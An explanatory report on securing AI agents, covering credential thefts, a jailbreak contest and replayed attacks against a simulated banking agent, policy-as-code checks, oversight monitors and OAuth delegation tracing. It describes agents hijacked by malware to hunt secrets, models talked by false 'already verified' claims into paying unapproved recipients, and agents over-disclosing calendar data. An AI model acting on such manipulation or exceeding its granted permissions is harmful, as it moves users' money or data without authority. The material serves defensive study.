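Attackers have also used their victims' own agents. Microsoft describes malware called s1ngularity that took over AI command-line tools on people's computers and used them to look for secrets. It leaked about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims. The agents made the search easier, but the malware was already running on those computers and could probably have searched many of the files without them.

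### Would better tokens have helped?

Vendors often present short-lived or sender-constrained tokens as the answer to these thefts. They would have helped in some of them.

| Incident | Short-lived access tokens | Audience limits | Sender-constrained tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Little help, as the thief also had refresh tokens | No help at Salesforce | Would have blocked copied tokens if the keys were stored elsewhere |
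| Vercel | Helpful only if the grant behind them also expired | No help at the service the token was for | Would probably have blocked use on another machine |
| ConnectWise | No help, as the attacker could request new tokens | No help | Little or no help |
| Secrets on GitHub | No help while the secret still worked | No help | No help if the secret was enough to request a token |
| Steering an agent | No help during the session | No help with the agent's own tools | No help |

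The attacker's last step, the export from Cloudflare, was so quick that even a token valid for five minutes could have been enough. Short token lifetimes would have interrupted the days of exploration before it, but only if the attacker couldn't renew access, and The Hacker News reports that the attacker also had refresh tokens. OAuth usually requires a web service to authenticate when it uses a refresh token, but that protection is weak if the service's secret is stored beside the token.

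Audience limits do little in any of these cases because the attackers used the credentials at the services they were meant for.

Sender-constrained tokens address the Drift theft most directly. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) argues that DPoP prevents this kind of replay. Okta sells products that support DPoP, but the argument is sound if the thief gets only the token and not the key. The Salesloft attacker had entered the cloud environment that held the tokens, so DPoP would have helped only if the keys were kept somewhere safer, such as in hardware that signs requests without revealing the key.

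The ConnectWise attacker could apparently authenticate as the backup app. An attacker who can do that, or who finds an application's secret on GitHub, can generate a new DPoP key and request tokens tied to it. Workload credentials would help more in the GitHub case, because developers would have no permanent secret to publish by accident.

Okta's experience is the closest thing to a test. Okta used Drift, and the attacker tried a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce system. The attempt failed because Okta accepted such connections only from approved network addresses. Okta was also a Gainsight customer and credits similar controls with protecting it in the Gainsight attack. Salesloft and Gainsight had published the addresses their software used, so other customers could have set up the same restriction.

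Few companies restricted Drift's connections to approved IP addresses. CyberScoop explains that setting up these restrictions is laborious manual work and needs help from every vendor involved. An attacker operating from inside Drift's own systems might also have been able to use an approved address. In the ConnectWise case, the requests came from a commercial hosting provider, while the app's normal traffic came from Microsoft's private network. A similar rule could have blocked those requests if customers had been able to apply one to that app.

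### One shared key or fifty separate ones

Giving each agent its own credential limits what a thief gains by stealing one. Suppose a company has 50 agents that each need 3 services and together use 12. If the agents share one key, a thief who copies it from any of them can reach all 12 services. The thief can reach only 3 if each agent has a separate credential for the services it needs, and the company can disable the affected agent without stopping the other 49.

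The objection is that the company now has 50 credentials to protect. However, sharing a key does not make a leak less likely if every agent still keeps a copy. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak is the same under both arrangements:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Having many agent accounts increases the work of reviewing and closing them. Okta reports that attackers who use stolen passwords often get in through accounts left over from departed users or forgotten services, and these accounts tend to have no clear owner. Fifty agent accounts could all end up abandoned in the same way. Automatically issued credentials that expire reduce this risk, but someone still has to remove the permissions behind them.

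The number of accounts is a poor measure of danger, because fifty accounts that can each read one folder may be safer than a single account that can read everything. Adversa AI warns that the average company has 82 machine identities for every human one, but that ratio doesn't measure how much each identity can access.

Separate credentials also give little protection if one platform stores them all. Each Drift customer had its own tokens, but an attacker who got into Salesloft's systems could take the tokens of hundreds of customers. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes Google analyst Tyler McLellan, who said that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of any organization linked to Drift.

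An agent platform's vault keeps keys away from the language model but also gathers them in one place. WAG replaces many stored keys with a signing key that would be just as valuable to a thief. Separation works best when the platform cannot use every credential at once, for instance because each customer has a separate signing key in separate hardware.

### What attackers choose

The recorded thefts are stronger evidence that accumulated permissions increase damage than that attackers prefer to target agents. The breaches at Drift, Gainsight, Klue and ConnectWise each exposed many customers. Only Drift was an AI product, and The Hacker News reports that Google assessed that campaign as opportunistic. Attackers appear to value suppliers that hold access to many organizations, whether or not those suppliers use agents.

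People remain attractive targets for attackers. Microsoft (2026) describes a group called Storm-2949 that took over employees' accounts by deception. The group tried to add its own credentials to an application's account so that it could return later, but its permissions were too narrow. It then went back to deceiving employees, took over three more of their accounts, and copied files from cloud storage.

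In Microsoft's figures on attacks against AI systems in its Azure cloud, malicious links accounted for 52% of observed attack activity, attempts to get around a model's safety rules for 16%, abuse of tools and agents for 12%, and abuse of identities and credentials for 10%. The figures cover only attacks on AI systems, so they cannot show whether attackers prefer those systems to payroll software or employees' laptops.

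The small number of known thefts from agents is weak evidence too. In Postman's survey, only a quarter of organizations had agents calling their APIs in production, so attackers may have had few agents to attack. Investigators may also record a stolen agent token as ordinary OAuth abuse.

A fair comparison would need the number of accounts of each kind as well as the number of break-ins:

relative rate = (agents compromised ÷ agents deployed) ÷ (other accounts compromised ÷ other accounts in use)

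A result above 1 would mean that agents suffer more break-ins per account. The comparison could show that attackers prefer agents only if it also matched them with other accounts that have similar permissions and internet exposure. Otherwise, a high rate might mean only that companies protect their agents badly.

Fake credentials, which security teams already plant to detect intruders, could test more directly whether attackers prefer agents. A team could label some as belonging to agents and others to backup programs or employees, give them all the same apparent access, and record which ones intruders try first. Incident reports would also be more useful if they specified whether the attacker stole a credential, steered an agent or broke into a platform, and which of the available permissions the attacker used.

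## Do policy checks stop harmful actions, and who can write the rules?

A policy engine could limit the damage from a hijacked agent, however the attacker gained control. This requires rules that forbid what their owner wants to prevent, and a check that enforces them. Experiments published in 2026 give fairly good evidence that checks can block forbidden actions, but the evidence that anyone can reliably write the rules is weaker.

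### A contest against a simulated bank

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, a specification for checking each tool call before it runs. The passport is a signed list of an agent's capabilities and limits, such as a maximum payment. A policy engine evaluates each call using simple comparisons and lists of permitted values, and the agent's framework enforces the decision. The engine refuses the call if the passport is invalid or no policy covers the action, and it signs a record of every decision. A hosted version took a median of 53 milliseconds per decision, excluding network time.

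APort Technologies, the company Uchibeke founded to develop the system, tested it in a public contest. Participants talked to an AI banking agent and tried to make it transfer money. At the easiest level, where the passport permitted payments to anyone, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. At the hardest level, none of the 879 attempts succeeded, and nobody won the $5,000 prize.

The policy engine was running at both levels, so these figures don't compare an agent with a policy check to one without. At the easiest level, the engine let payments through because its rules allowed them. At the hardest, the passport granted no ability to pay anyone, so an engine that refused every request would have scored just as well. The contest does show that attackers can get a model to request a payment and still not receive the money.

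### The same attacks with and without the check

In September, *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) made a fairer comparison. It tested 14 models from 8 companies by replaying 4,371 attacks that people had written for the contest. The models faced the attacks both with an unguarded payment tool and with the policy check in front of it. Some runs used only the attacker's last message, and others used the whole conversation. Of the 244,776 planned evaluations, 225,964 finished.

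Level 1 permitted payments to anyone and Level 5 permitted none, so the informative results come from Levels 2 to 4. Level 2 allowed payments to three named recipients. Levels 3 and 4 allowed payments to only one recipient, with spending limits, and Level 4 also required an audit code.

Uchibeke recorded five outcomes separately: whether the model requested a payment, whether the bank carried it out, whether the policy allowed or denied the call, whether the recipient was on the approved list, and whether money reached a recipient the policy did not permit. Only the last outcome means the protection failed. A request to pay an approved supplier may be what the operator wants, so a benchmark that counted every request as a successful attack would mostly measure whether the agent did its job.

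| Evaluations at Levels 2 to 4 | Model alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| The model requested a payment | 28,543 | 25,527 |
| The bank made a payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| The payment went to an approved recipient | 28,380 | 25,370 |
| Money reached a recipient the policy did not permit | 140 | 0 |

The remaining outcome is the policy's decision on each call, which exists only when the check is used. The engine examined 25,640 transfer calls and denied 187 (0.7%). The recipient was forbidden in 148 cases, the amount was invalid in 17, the payment broke a limit in 13, and the audit code was missing in 9.

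Such a low denial count shows that the engine did not reach zero by refusing everything. It provides little evidence of how well the engine would handle many forbidden requests, because the models rarely made any. About 97% of the calls came from Level 4, where the operator instructed the agent to process documented payments to one approved address, and most attacks ended in a request to pay that address. Some of the allowed calls may still have been illegitimate, since an attacker could have persuaded the agent to make a payment that nobody owed. The count also can't be used to estimate how often the check would block ordinary customers, because every message came from an attacker.

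The zero itself needs a margin of error. Many evaluations used attacks from the same contest session, so they are not independent, and Uchibeke counts sessions instead. When a failure occurs in none of *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/*n*:

3 ÷ 790 sessions ≈ 0.38%

Without the check, 24 of the 790 sessions (3.0%) led to at least one forbidden transfer. One session accounted for 67 of the 140 forbidden transfers.

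Most of these transfers (111) happened because the model acted on false evidence in the attacker's messages that the recipient had already passed verification. The engine had no access to the conversation and compared the actual recipient with the approved list, so the false evidence did not affect its decision.

Uchibeke designed, ran and analysed the test of a product from Uchibeke's own company. The main outcome comes from records of executed tool calls rather than anyone's judgment, and the data and analysis script are public, which limits the room for bias. However, the engine at Level 4 was stricter than the published policy, and five of the 14 models made no forbidden transfer even without the engine. The test also used a simulated bank with one tool. The result is strong evidence that an engine can enforce a list of recipients, but much weaker evidence that it can enforce spending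 caps, because only 13 denials were for breaking a limit.

### Does the check let permitted requests through?

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for errors that a collection of attacks cannot reveal. Its benchmark keeps an operation fixed, including the amount and recipient, and changes only the evidence of permission. For example, a refund is lawful while the agent holds an active delegation and forbidden after someone revokes it. Each of the 50 scenarios has two lawful and two forbidden versions, so a check that always refuses gets half the versions wrong. Three security experts independently labelled the 200 versions and agreed on 186.

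The guardrails in this study were language models that read the policy and the evidence, so the results do not measure the accuracy of engines such as Cedar. Two of the eight configurations judged all 160 test cases correctly. A model built to detect unsafe content allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations, probably because an operation such as an unauthorized refund is not offensive content.

When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, for a structured explanation with its decision, it gave no usable answer in 117 to 124 of the 160 cases, depending on the run. The system blocked the operation each time, so this setup looked safe in a simple count that treated these failures as denials. In another run, the same setup let through no forbidden operations but completed only 10 of 80 lawful ones. Forcing the model's output into a fixed format raised the number of lawful operations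 completed to 71, and the system still let through no forbidden ones.

A second set of tests used 1,215 requests from public examples for Cedar and OpenFGA, with the engines' own decisions as the correct answers. Qwen3.5-27B agreed with the engines on 99.1% of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard on 84.2% and Qwen3.5-9B on 69.4%. Qwen3.5-27B's only wrong approval let a user open a folder because the user owned one document inside it. When Jing and colleagues added gpt-oss-safeguard as a second reviewer, it rejected that request, but it also rejected 171 permitted requests that Qwen3.5-27B had approved.

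Larger models would probably make fewer errors, but if an organization has already written a rule in Cedar, asking a language model to interpret it only adds a source of error. Model reviewers make more sense for rules that nobody can express formally, provided someone also tests the reviewers on lawful requests.

### Valid rules with the wrong meaning

An engine cannot correct a rule that its author got wrong. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, give the example of a company that lets its finance managers make payments only in business hours. The invoice must also have approval, unless the manager is using the corporate network. The exception for the network lifts the invoice requirement but not the time limit. For a finance manager, the intended rule is:

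business hours ∧ (approved invoice ∨ corporate network)

A natural way to write it is to add the exception as a separate permission:

(business hours ∧ approved invoice) ∨ corporate network

Both versions are valid Cedar, but the second lets a manager on the corporate network issue a payment at midnight.

Zhou and colleagues measured how often language models make such mistakes. They gave each model 375 written requirements with their schemas and allowed one attempt at each. A policy counted as correct only if it passed every check in a verification plan, a set of statements about which requests it must allow and which it must refuse.

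| Model | Valid Cedar | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.87% | 33.60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.00% | 30.67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 45.07% | 2.67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after RAISE training | 99.20% | 46.93% |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, the leading commercial models in the test, almost always wrote valid policies but got the meaning right only about a third of the time. The average policy from each model passed more than 70% of its checks, so the wrong policies were often partly right, which makes their errors harder to find by reading.

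RAISE first trains a small model on 4,386 verified policies. The model then practises on new requirements, and when all its attempts fail, a symbolic checker describes the failed checks and gives examples of requests that the policies decided wrongly. Most of the improvement came from the first stage, which raised the model's score to 42.93%. Giving that partly trained model its specific errors and another attempt raised the score to 64.00%, whereas reporting only that it had failed added two points.

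The comparison with the commercial models somewhat favours RAISE because the test requirements came from the same 44 subject areas as the training data, and the same software produced the verification plans for both. The trained model may have learned how that software interprets ambiguous sentences, and the plans can be wrong.

### Approving the meaning one sentence at a time

That software is AUTOCEDAR, by Vatsa and colleagues from the same research group as Zhou. It is meant to settle what the requirements mean before a model writes the policy.

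1. A model proposes the schema in small parts, and a reviewer approves or rejects each one. The reviewer can be a person or another model.
2. The model works out which requests each sentence of the requirements affects and writes a short Cedar condition for it. The reviewer sees that condition in plain English beside the original sentence.
3. Ordinary code combines the approved conditions into floors, which contain requests that the policy must allow, and ceilings, which contain the most it may allow.
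4. The model writes the full policy, and Cedar's symbolic compiler compares it with the floors and ceilings. If the comparison fails, the model learns whether to loosen or tighten the policy and, where possible, sees a request that the policy decided wrongly. It can try up to 20 times by default.

With *S*(*P*) as the set of requests that policy *P* allows, the finished policy must satisfy

floor ⊆ *S*(*P*) ⊆ ceiling

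for each kind of request. If the requirements list every permitted case, the floors together equal the ceiling and leave the model no freedom.

AUTOCEDAR found a passing policy for all 221 benchmark tasks that came with a schema and a verification plan, but these tasks test only the fourth step. A more demanding test started from 200 written requirements, each with a schema and a hidden reference policy. AUTOCEDAR's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases (89%), compared with 132 (66%) when the same model wrote the policy directly.

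Three of the other runs did not finish, and the remaining 19 produced policies that passed all their checks but were still wrong because the approved target was wrong. Vatsa and colleagues report that in 16 cases the floor included requests that the reference policy denied, in 2 the ceiling excluded requests that it allowed, and in 1 both errors occurred. So 17 of the 19 policies granted access they should have denied, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

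If about a tenth of RAISE's plans are also wrong, its scores contain some error in both directions, but not nearly enough to explain why the commercial models failed two thirds of the time.

AUTOCEDAR is designed for human reviewers, but Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated it with them. In a small study, 14 participants compared finished policies and preferred AUTOCEDAR's in 82 of 98 answers. Choosing the better of two policies is easier than noticing that a condition under review leaves something out.

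*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a system that relies more heavily on models. One model turns an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and written policies into Cedar rules. A program checks the rules for syntax errors, schema errors and contradictions. Another model then judges whether the rules match the original text, so no person has to approve their meaning.

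They applied it to 88 written rules for agents that handle medical records, 23 of which an earlier research team had coded by hand. They then replayed recorded agent runs through the new policies, which blocked 253 of the 259 runs on ordinary tasks in which the agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues interpret the high block rates as broader coverage of the written rules.

That may be right, since two of the most frequently applied rules required the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before making a change. But a policy that forbade every change would have scored higher. Without a list of changes that should have been allowed, the figures don't show whether the rules were thorough or excessive. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers switch off protections that are too restrictive.

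Model-written policies may work best for a single organization with a stable vocabulary. After Zhou and colleagues trained their small model on 1,024 examples from one fictional company, it wrote correct policies for 243 of 256 new combinations of rules, up from 20 before. Someone still has to provide verified examples and decide what the company's sentences mean. A model can draft most of the policy, but the person who approves it should know the work well enough to say, for instance, whether managers may ever pay at night.

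### An allowed decision and a different action

Even a correct rule and a correct engine may not stop a harmful action. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Policy Engines* that an "allow" means only that the policies the engine received permit the request it received. Suppose two departments must agree to an action, and the first department's policy permits it but the second's forbids it. If another component sends the engine only the first policy, the engine correctly answers "allow". The action may also change after the decision, so that the engine approves removing one person from a group but a different person is removed.

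Wang and colleagues, who work at the security company Havenlon, propose a further check before execution, called a binding-complete admission contract. It uses a trusted list of required policy sources, separate from the policies the engine loaded. The system confirms each policy's issuer, version and hash, and checks that the action, target and circumstances match those in the engine's decision. If a required policy is missing or the system cannot confirm one of these facts, it does not admit the action.

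Wang and colleagues tested the proposal with OPA and Cedar in 72 scenarios, which gave 144 records. Of these, 111 met expectations, mostly because the system correctly withheld admission. A later review found that the system would still admit a payment after someone deleted a required field from the request. The reference program had the same defect, so comparing the two had not revealed it. The researchers did not connect the contract to a system that carries out actions, and they acknowledge that a conventional engine with a well-built wrapper could make the same checks. The trusted list is also a kind of rule, and its author can leave a department off it.

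*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories from three deployed agent products. In 12, the user's approval did not cover what the agent then did. In the other five, the approval remained usable after something important had changed, such as the contents of an approved script. All the reported flaws have since been fixed.

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is to check authority when the action takes effect. The service that makes the change confirms, in the same indivisible step, that a valid approval covers this exact action, so nobody can revoke the approval between the check and the change.

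All the evidence for allowing an action must also come from one approval. Suppose a manager approves an edit to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and the manager approves the edit again but then withdraws the second approval. A check that tests each condition separately could find that the first approval is still active and that the second names the current version, and so allow the edit even though no active approval covers version 8.

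In tests with LangChain, a common agent framework, this method refused 28 changes that the unprotected version made without authority. In coding tasks, 12 agents received approval to publish to a production system and then silently lost it. A service that checked only whether the files had changed published all 12 agents' work, and the protected service published none of it. The extra check took less than a millisecond on average. Its main drawback is that every service has to build it in, because an agent framework cannot control when another company's database saves a change.

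### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Most of these checks evaluate one call at a time. Uchibeke lists this as a limitation of the Open Agent Passport, because small transfers can add up. *ToolGuardian* (2026) gives an example with two individually harmless tools, one that queries a database and one that updates a GitHub project. Using them in that order can send private records outside the company. *ChainCaps* (2026) calls this "permission laundering".

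An engine can catch many such sequences if it keeps a record of earlier actions. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave an open model a calendar task in which each disclosure was permissible but too many together exceeded what the user had agreed to. The agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the task's purpose reduced this only to 20. A guard that tracked everything disclosed so far reduced it to zero and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. Another model never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

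Some violations show up only when runs are compared. Suppose a scheduling assistant may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run, the user has an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers ten o'clock. In another, the same hours are free, but the meeting is a confidential job interview and the assistant offers eleven. Each offer is acceptable on its own, but the difference between them suggests that the assistant's answer depends on why the user is busy, which it should not reveal.

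Let *h* be what the assistant knows, *D*(*h*) the part it may use, and *o* what it discloses. For any two runs of the same task, the rule is:

*D*(*h*₁) = *D*(*h*₂) ⇒ *o*₁ = *o*₂

A run compared with itself always satisfies this rule, so no run can violate it alone. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore cannot detect this kind of violation, however capable its model is.

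The researchers also showed the calendar example to nine language models. Eight of them never objected when they judged one action at a time. When they saw both runs together, seven of those eight flagged the problem in all 30 trials, and the other did so in 17. The ninth model objected in 3 of 30 trials when it judged single actions and in all 30 when it saw both runs. Real assistants choose partly at random, so a difference between two runs may be due to chance, and an auditor would need many comparisons.

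No one knows how often agents leak information this way. Pandey and colleagues found no leak in 80 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A simpler protection than a monitor is to give the component that writes the offer only the free and busy times, not the reasons for them. This prevents the leak, but the assistant also loses any legitimate benefit from knowing more.

### Finding the part that failed

A harmful action can get past a policy check because of a problem with the engine, the rules, the input data or the enforcement point. An investigator could check for these causes in the following order.

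1. Compare the service's record of completed actions with the log of decisions. If an action has no decision, or differs from the one the engine allowed, the enforcement point failed. The PocketOS deletion would fail here, as would the 12 advisories in which an approval did not cover the action.
2. Compare the engine's input with the facts at the time. A false price, a missing policy or an incomplete history of earlier payments is a failure of the input data.
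3. Give the same input and rules to an independently written engine. If the answers differ, at least one engine is wrong. Language models that act as engines will often fail this test, as the results of Jing and colleagues show.
4. If everything matches so far, ask the owner of the rule whether the action should have gone ahead. If the answer is no, the rule is wrong or missing. *Agenra* (2026), which describes an engine with a formally verified core, makes the same point that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement that nobody put in the policy.

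The same steps work for lawful requests that the system refused, but only if someone has listed in advance which requests must succeed. For harmful sequences of actions, the owner has to judge the whole task, because each action on its own would pass the fourth step.

None of these experiments tests all four parts together. Vault supplied the rules and the input data, so its result of zero applies only to the engine and the enforcement point. AUTOCEDAR and RAISE tested only the rules. A combined test would start with a company's written requirements, have the company's staff approve the machine-written policy, and then run agents on matched permitted and forbidden tasks. During some of those tasks, the testers would revoke approvals, supply false data or divide a forbidden action into permitted steps. They would then trace each wrong outcome to one of the four parts.

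## Can an agent's action be traced to a responsible person?

A company that traces a harmful action to a faulty rule knows what to repair, but it may still not know which agent took the action or who asked for it. With current standards, a company can identify both fairly well when the request stays inside one organization. Tracing is harder when a request passes between organizations, when an agent serves several people, or when hostile text caused the action.

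### What an audit record needs

IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), the July version of the AIMS draft, sets a minimum for audit records.

| Question | What the record must contain |
|---|---|
| Who acted? | The agent's authenticated identifier |
| For whom? | The user or system that delegated the work, if there was one |
| What happened? | The resource or tool, the requested action and the decision |
| When, and as part of what? | The time and an identifier that connects records of the same request |
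| What influenced the decision? | The agent's security checks or risk level at the time |
| Why did access change? | Any revocation or similar response, and its cause |

The logs must also be tamper-evident, so that an investigator can detect later changes to them.

The list doesn't include the permission. A record could meet the minimum and show that a service let an agent delete a file, but not which approval or token allowed this. A service can fill the gap by logging an identifier or hash of the token. Kasselman and colleagues prefer this to logging the whole token, which a thief could copy from the log.

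An agent's identifier can also be ambiguous because, under WAG, it is unique only within the issuer that vouches for it. Agents of two different customers could therefore have the same identifier. Carleton requires audit records to use the issuer and the agent identifier together, or a longer identifier that contains the customer's part of the platform. Anthropic uses one issuer for all Claude Tag customers, so a service that accepts those agents should log the organization ID as well.

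The August WAG draft only outlines the rest of its logging. The authorization server records the ID of each assertion it accepts, and the service records the agent's identifier and the properties it relied on. If an agent obtained several tokens within a few minutes, the two logs might not show which token it used. The connecting identifier that AIMS requires would solve this.

### Three logs of the same deletion

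Suppose an agent deletes a report from a company's file store. What the store can log depends on how the agent identified itself.

| | Shared key | Impersonated user | Delegated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | Any program that has the key | Apparently the user | The agent |
| For whom? | Unknown | The user | The user |
| Under which permission? | Everything the key allows | The user's access, or part of it | The part that the user delegated |
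| What can the company cut off? | Every program that uses the key | The user's access, including the agent's | This agent's access for this user |

Lombardo describes an agent whose credentials are not tied to it as "essentially a privileged insider with no audit trail". With a shared key, the gap is obvious, because nobody reading the log would think that it identified a person. Impersonation is more misleading, because the log names a specific person who may not be responsible. An employee could face questions about a deletion that they neither made nor requested.

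### One request through two agents

OAuth's method for preserving both names is token exchange. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a finished IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines it.

Ibrahim and Li (2026) show why this matters with an example in *Overlaying Governance*. Alice, a software developer, uses an agent called Planner, which gives part of the work to a second agent, DocReader. DocReader has to read a design document. With token exchange, the request could go as follows.

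1. Alice logs in and allows Planner to act for her. The authorization server issues a token that Planner can use to call DocReader. Its subject is Alice and its actor is Planner.
2. Planner sends DocReader the token and asks it to read the document.
3. DocReader cannot use this token at the document store, because the token's audience is DocReader. It sends the token to the authorization server as the subject token, together with an actor token that proves its own identity, and names the document store as its target.
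4. The authorization server checks both tokens and decides whether DocReader may act for Alice. The subject token can help by naming, in a claim called `may_act`, who is allowed to do so.
5. The server issues a new token. DocReader presents it to the document store, which makes its decision and logs the names.

Without its issuer and expiry time, the final token might look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "Alice",
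  "aud": "document-store",
  "scope": "documents:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "DocReader",
    "act": { "sub": "Planner" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` claim identifies the current actor, and the `act` claim nested inside it identifies the previous one. A longer chain has more layers, with the earliest actor in the innermost claim.

Jones and colleagues allow the document store to base its decision only on the token's main claims and the current actor. They treat earlier actors as information for the record. If the company distrusts Planner, the document store can log Planner's involvement but cannot refuse the request because of it, so the authorization server has to refuse at step 4.

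This nested token names the person, but neither agent signs it, so the document store also has to trust the authorization server for both the name and the earlier steps. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an individual draft from March, proposes a separate claim that would make each delegation cryptographically verifiable. The proposal partly answers Otsuka and colleagues' complaint that no deployed protocol proves who authorized the last action in a chain.

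### Where permissions should narrow

At each step, the next agent should receive no more than the previous one had, and preferably less:

DocReader's permissions ⊆ Planner's permissions ⊆ Alice's permissions

Planner might be allowed to read and edit documents when DocReader only needs to read them. Token exchange lets the authorization server issue a token with fewer permissions but doesn't require it to, so the company has to add a rule like Strata's, which rejects any scope that wasn't in the original token.

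A careless request can also combine permissions in ways nobody intended. If an agent asks for several scopes at several services, Jones and colleagues interpret this as a request for every scope at every service:

{read, write} × {documents, code} = 4 permissions

An agent that needs to read documents and write code would also get permission to write documents if it used one token for both services. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this.

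For agents that delegate often, South describes an alternative that uses token formats called Macaroons and Biscuits. These let the holder add restrictions to a token without contacting the issuer, so Planner could immediately give DocReader a read-only version. But the authorization server would have no record of this step, so the company would need to record it elsewhere. Revoking the restricted copy is also harder.

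### Where identity gets lost

The token issued at step 3 still names DocReader because DocReader sends an actor token. In RFC 8693's impersonation example, the client sends only the user's token and receives a new one that names only the user. Even with an actor token, the authorization server's policy determines whether the new token names both parties.

DocReader could also skip the exchange and forward Planner's token. If the document store did not check the token's audience, it would accept the token and log Planner as the actor.

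Systems may also read the agent's identity from different claims. AIMS puts the agent in the `client_id` claim and the user in the subject claim. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds that existing standards do not represent actors consistently across token types. It proposes one meaning for each claim: `client_id` identifies the registered application, the subject identifies whoever authorized the work, and `act` identifies the actor that carries it out. When many agents run inside one application, a log that keeps only `client_id` would then identify the application but not the agent.

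The record of who made a request can also be lost inside a service. A document store may use a dozen small programs to answer one request. If they pass the agent's access token to one another, it may end up in an error report or log file, where a thief could find it and use it to make a different request. To avoid this, the service can exchange the access token for a short-lived transaction token that contains the caller's identity, details such as a payment amount, and a unique transaction identifier. The internal programs pass this token along instead, and an investigator can use the identifier to find all their records of the request. Kasselman and colleagues also let a service exchange a transaction token for a new access token when it needs to call another service, so the request can still be traced.

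### Across organizations

South gives the example of a financial adviser agent that collects a customer's data from a bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. No single authorization server covers all three. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) extends token exchange to such cases.

The agent first exchanges its token at its own organization's authorization server for a signed grant addressed to the other organization's server. It presents the grant to that server, which issues an access token. The agent repeats this at each organizational boundary, and each token or grant carries the relevant identity information forward. The ID-JAG used for company-managed access is a specialized version of this method.

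This proposal is more mature than most drafts on agents. In August 2026, the chaining specification was in the queue for publication as a Proposed Standard. According to the IETF's summary, it has many implementations, including one in Keycloak, an open-source login server. But the organizations must still trust one another's authorization servers before the agent arrives.

Privacy rules can make an agent's action harder to trace. Kasselman and colleagues want a cross-organization exchange to reveal only what the receiving server needs for its decision, and Jones and colleagues allow tokens to identify a user by a pseudonym. The credit agency might therefore know only that customer 4821 of a certain bank authorized the request. That protects the customer, but only the bank can connect the number to a person, so tracing depends on the bank keeping its records and agreeing to help.

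### Checking the whole chain at once

Ibrahim and Li argue that a chain of tokens is a poor way to represent delegation, because each token's contents stay fixed while circumstances change. Their system, based on OpenFGA, stores delegations as relations in a database and checks the current relations on every request.

When Alice delegates to Planner, the system records this with any conditions, such as an expiry time. It records Planner's delegation to DocReader in the same way. Each running agent also has a session in a scope, which here means a part of the organization, such as a project or department. An agent may read a document only if it belongs to two groups:

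agents allowed = (agents with a session in the document's scope) ∩ (agents that a permitted person has delegated to, directly or through other agents)

If Alice loses access to the document or cancels the delegation to Planner, DocReader fails the next check unless another valid chain still covers it. Nobody has to find and cancel DocReader's tokens.

Ibrahim and Li prove that, under stated conditions on a company's existing rules, the system allows an agent to act only if some person has the permission and a valid chain connects that person to the agent. They also prove that adding agents to the existing rules doesn't change people's own access. The policy author must still decide which permissions count as narrower than others.

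The proof leaves a gap in tracing because it shows that a suitable person exists but not that this person asked for the action. Suppose Alice and Bob both delegate to Planner, and only Alice may read the design document. The published check tests whether Planner may read the document, and the definition of a session includes the agent but not the user. Planner could therefore pass the check through Alice's delegation while working for Bob. Recording the user in each session and checking that user's permissions would close the gap.

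Ibrahim and Li measured the overhead on artificial data they generated to resemble Google Drive and Slack, in 13 cases of different sizes. They compared the existing rules alone with the same rules plus agents, sessions and delegations. Each run had 1,000 operations. In the runs with agents, 20% of these added new delegations and sessions, while the runs without agents consisted only of checks.

| Case | Relations, without and with agents | Median check time, relative to baseline | Mean check time, relative to baseline | Median time to add a delegation |
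|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Drive | 120, 150 | 1.10× | 1.10× | 5.15 ms |
| Largest Drive | 766,600, 786,300 | 1.30× | 2.20× | 9.42 ms |
| Smallest Slack | 90, 120 | 1.00× | 1.01× | 4.50 ms |
| Largest Slack | 373,300, 386,700 | 1.22× | 2.16× | 5.23 ms |

The median check took less than 7 milliseconds in every case, a delay few users of an agent would notice. The mean roughly doubled in the largest cases because some checks were much slower than the rest. Writing new delegations during the checks may explain part of the increase, since the baseline had no writes. The test ran on a single computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. The results support the claim that checking delegation chains on every request is practical, but the test did not examine whether an investigator could use the records to find the right person.

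### Asking the user on another device

A company can make some actions easier to trace by requiring a person's approval just before they happen. Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which South recommends, collects this approval on the user's phone or another trusted device, outside the agent's software. The agent can supply a short description of the action, but it never receives the user's password. It can check the authorization server periodically for the result, wait for a notice that the result is ready, or receive the result directly.

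Many agents instead display their own confirmation button. Kasselman and colleagues do not accept a click on this button as authorization and require the agent to turn the click into an approval that the authorization server can verify, for example through CIBA. This rule is sensible because a hijacked agent could report a click that never happened, and the service receiving the request could not check.

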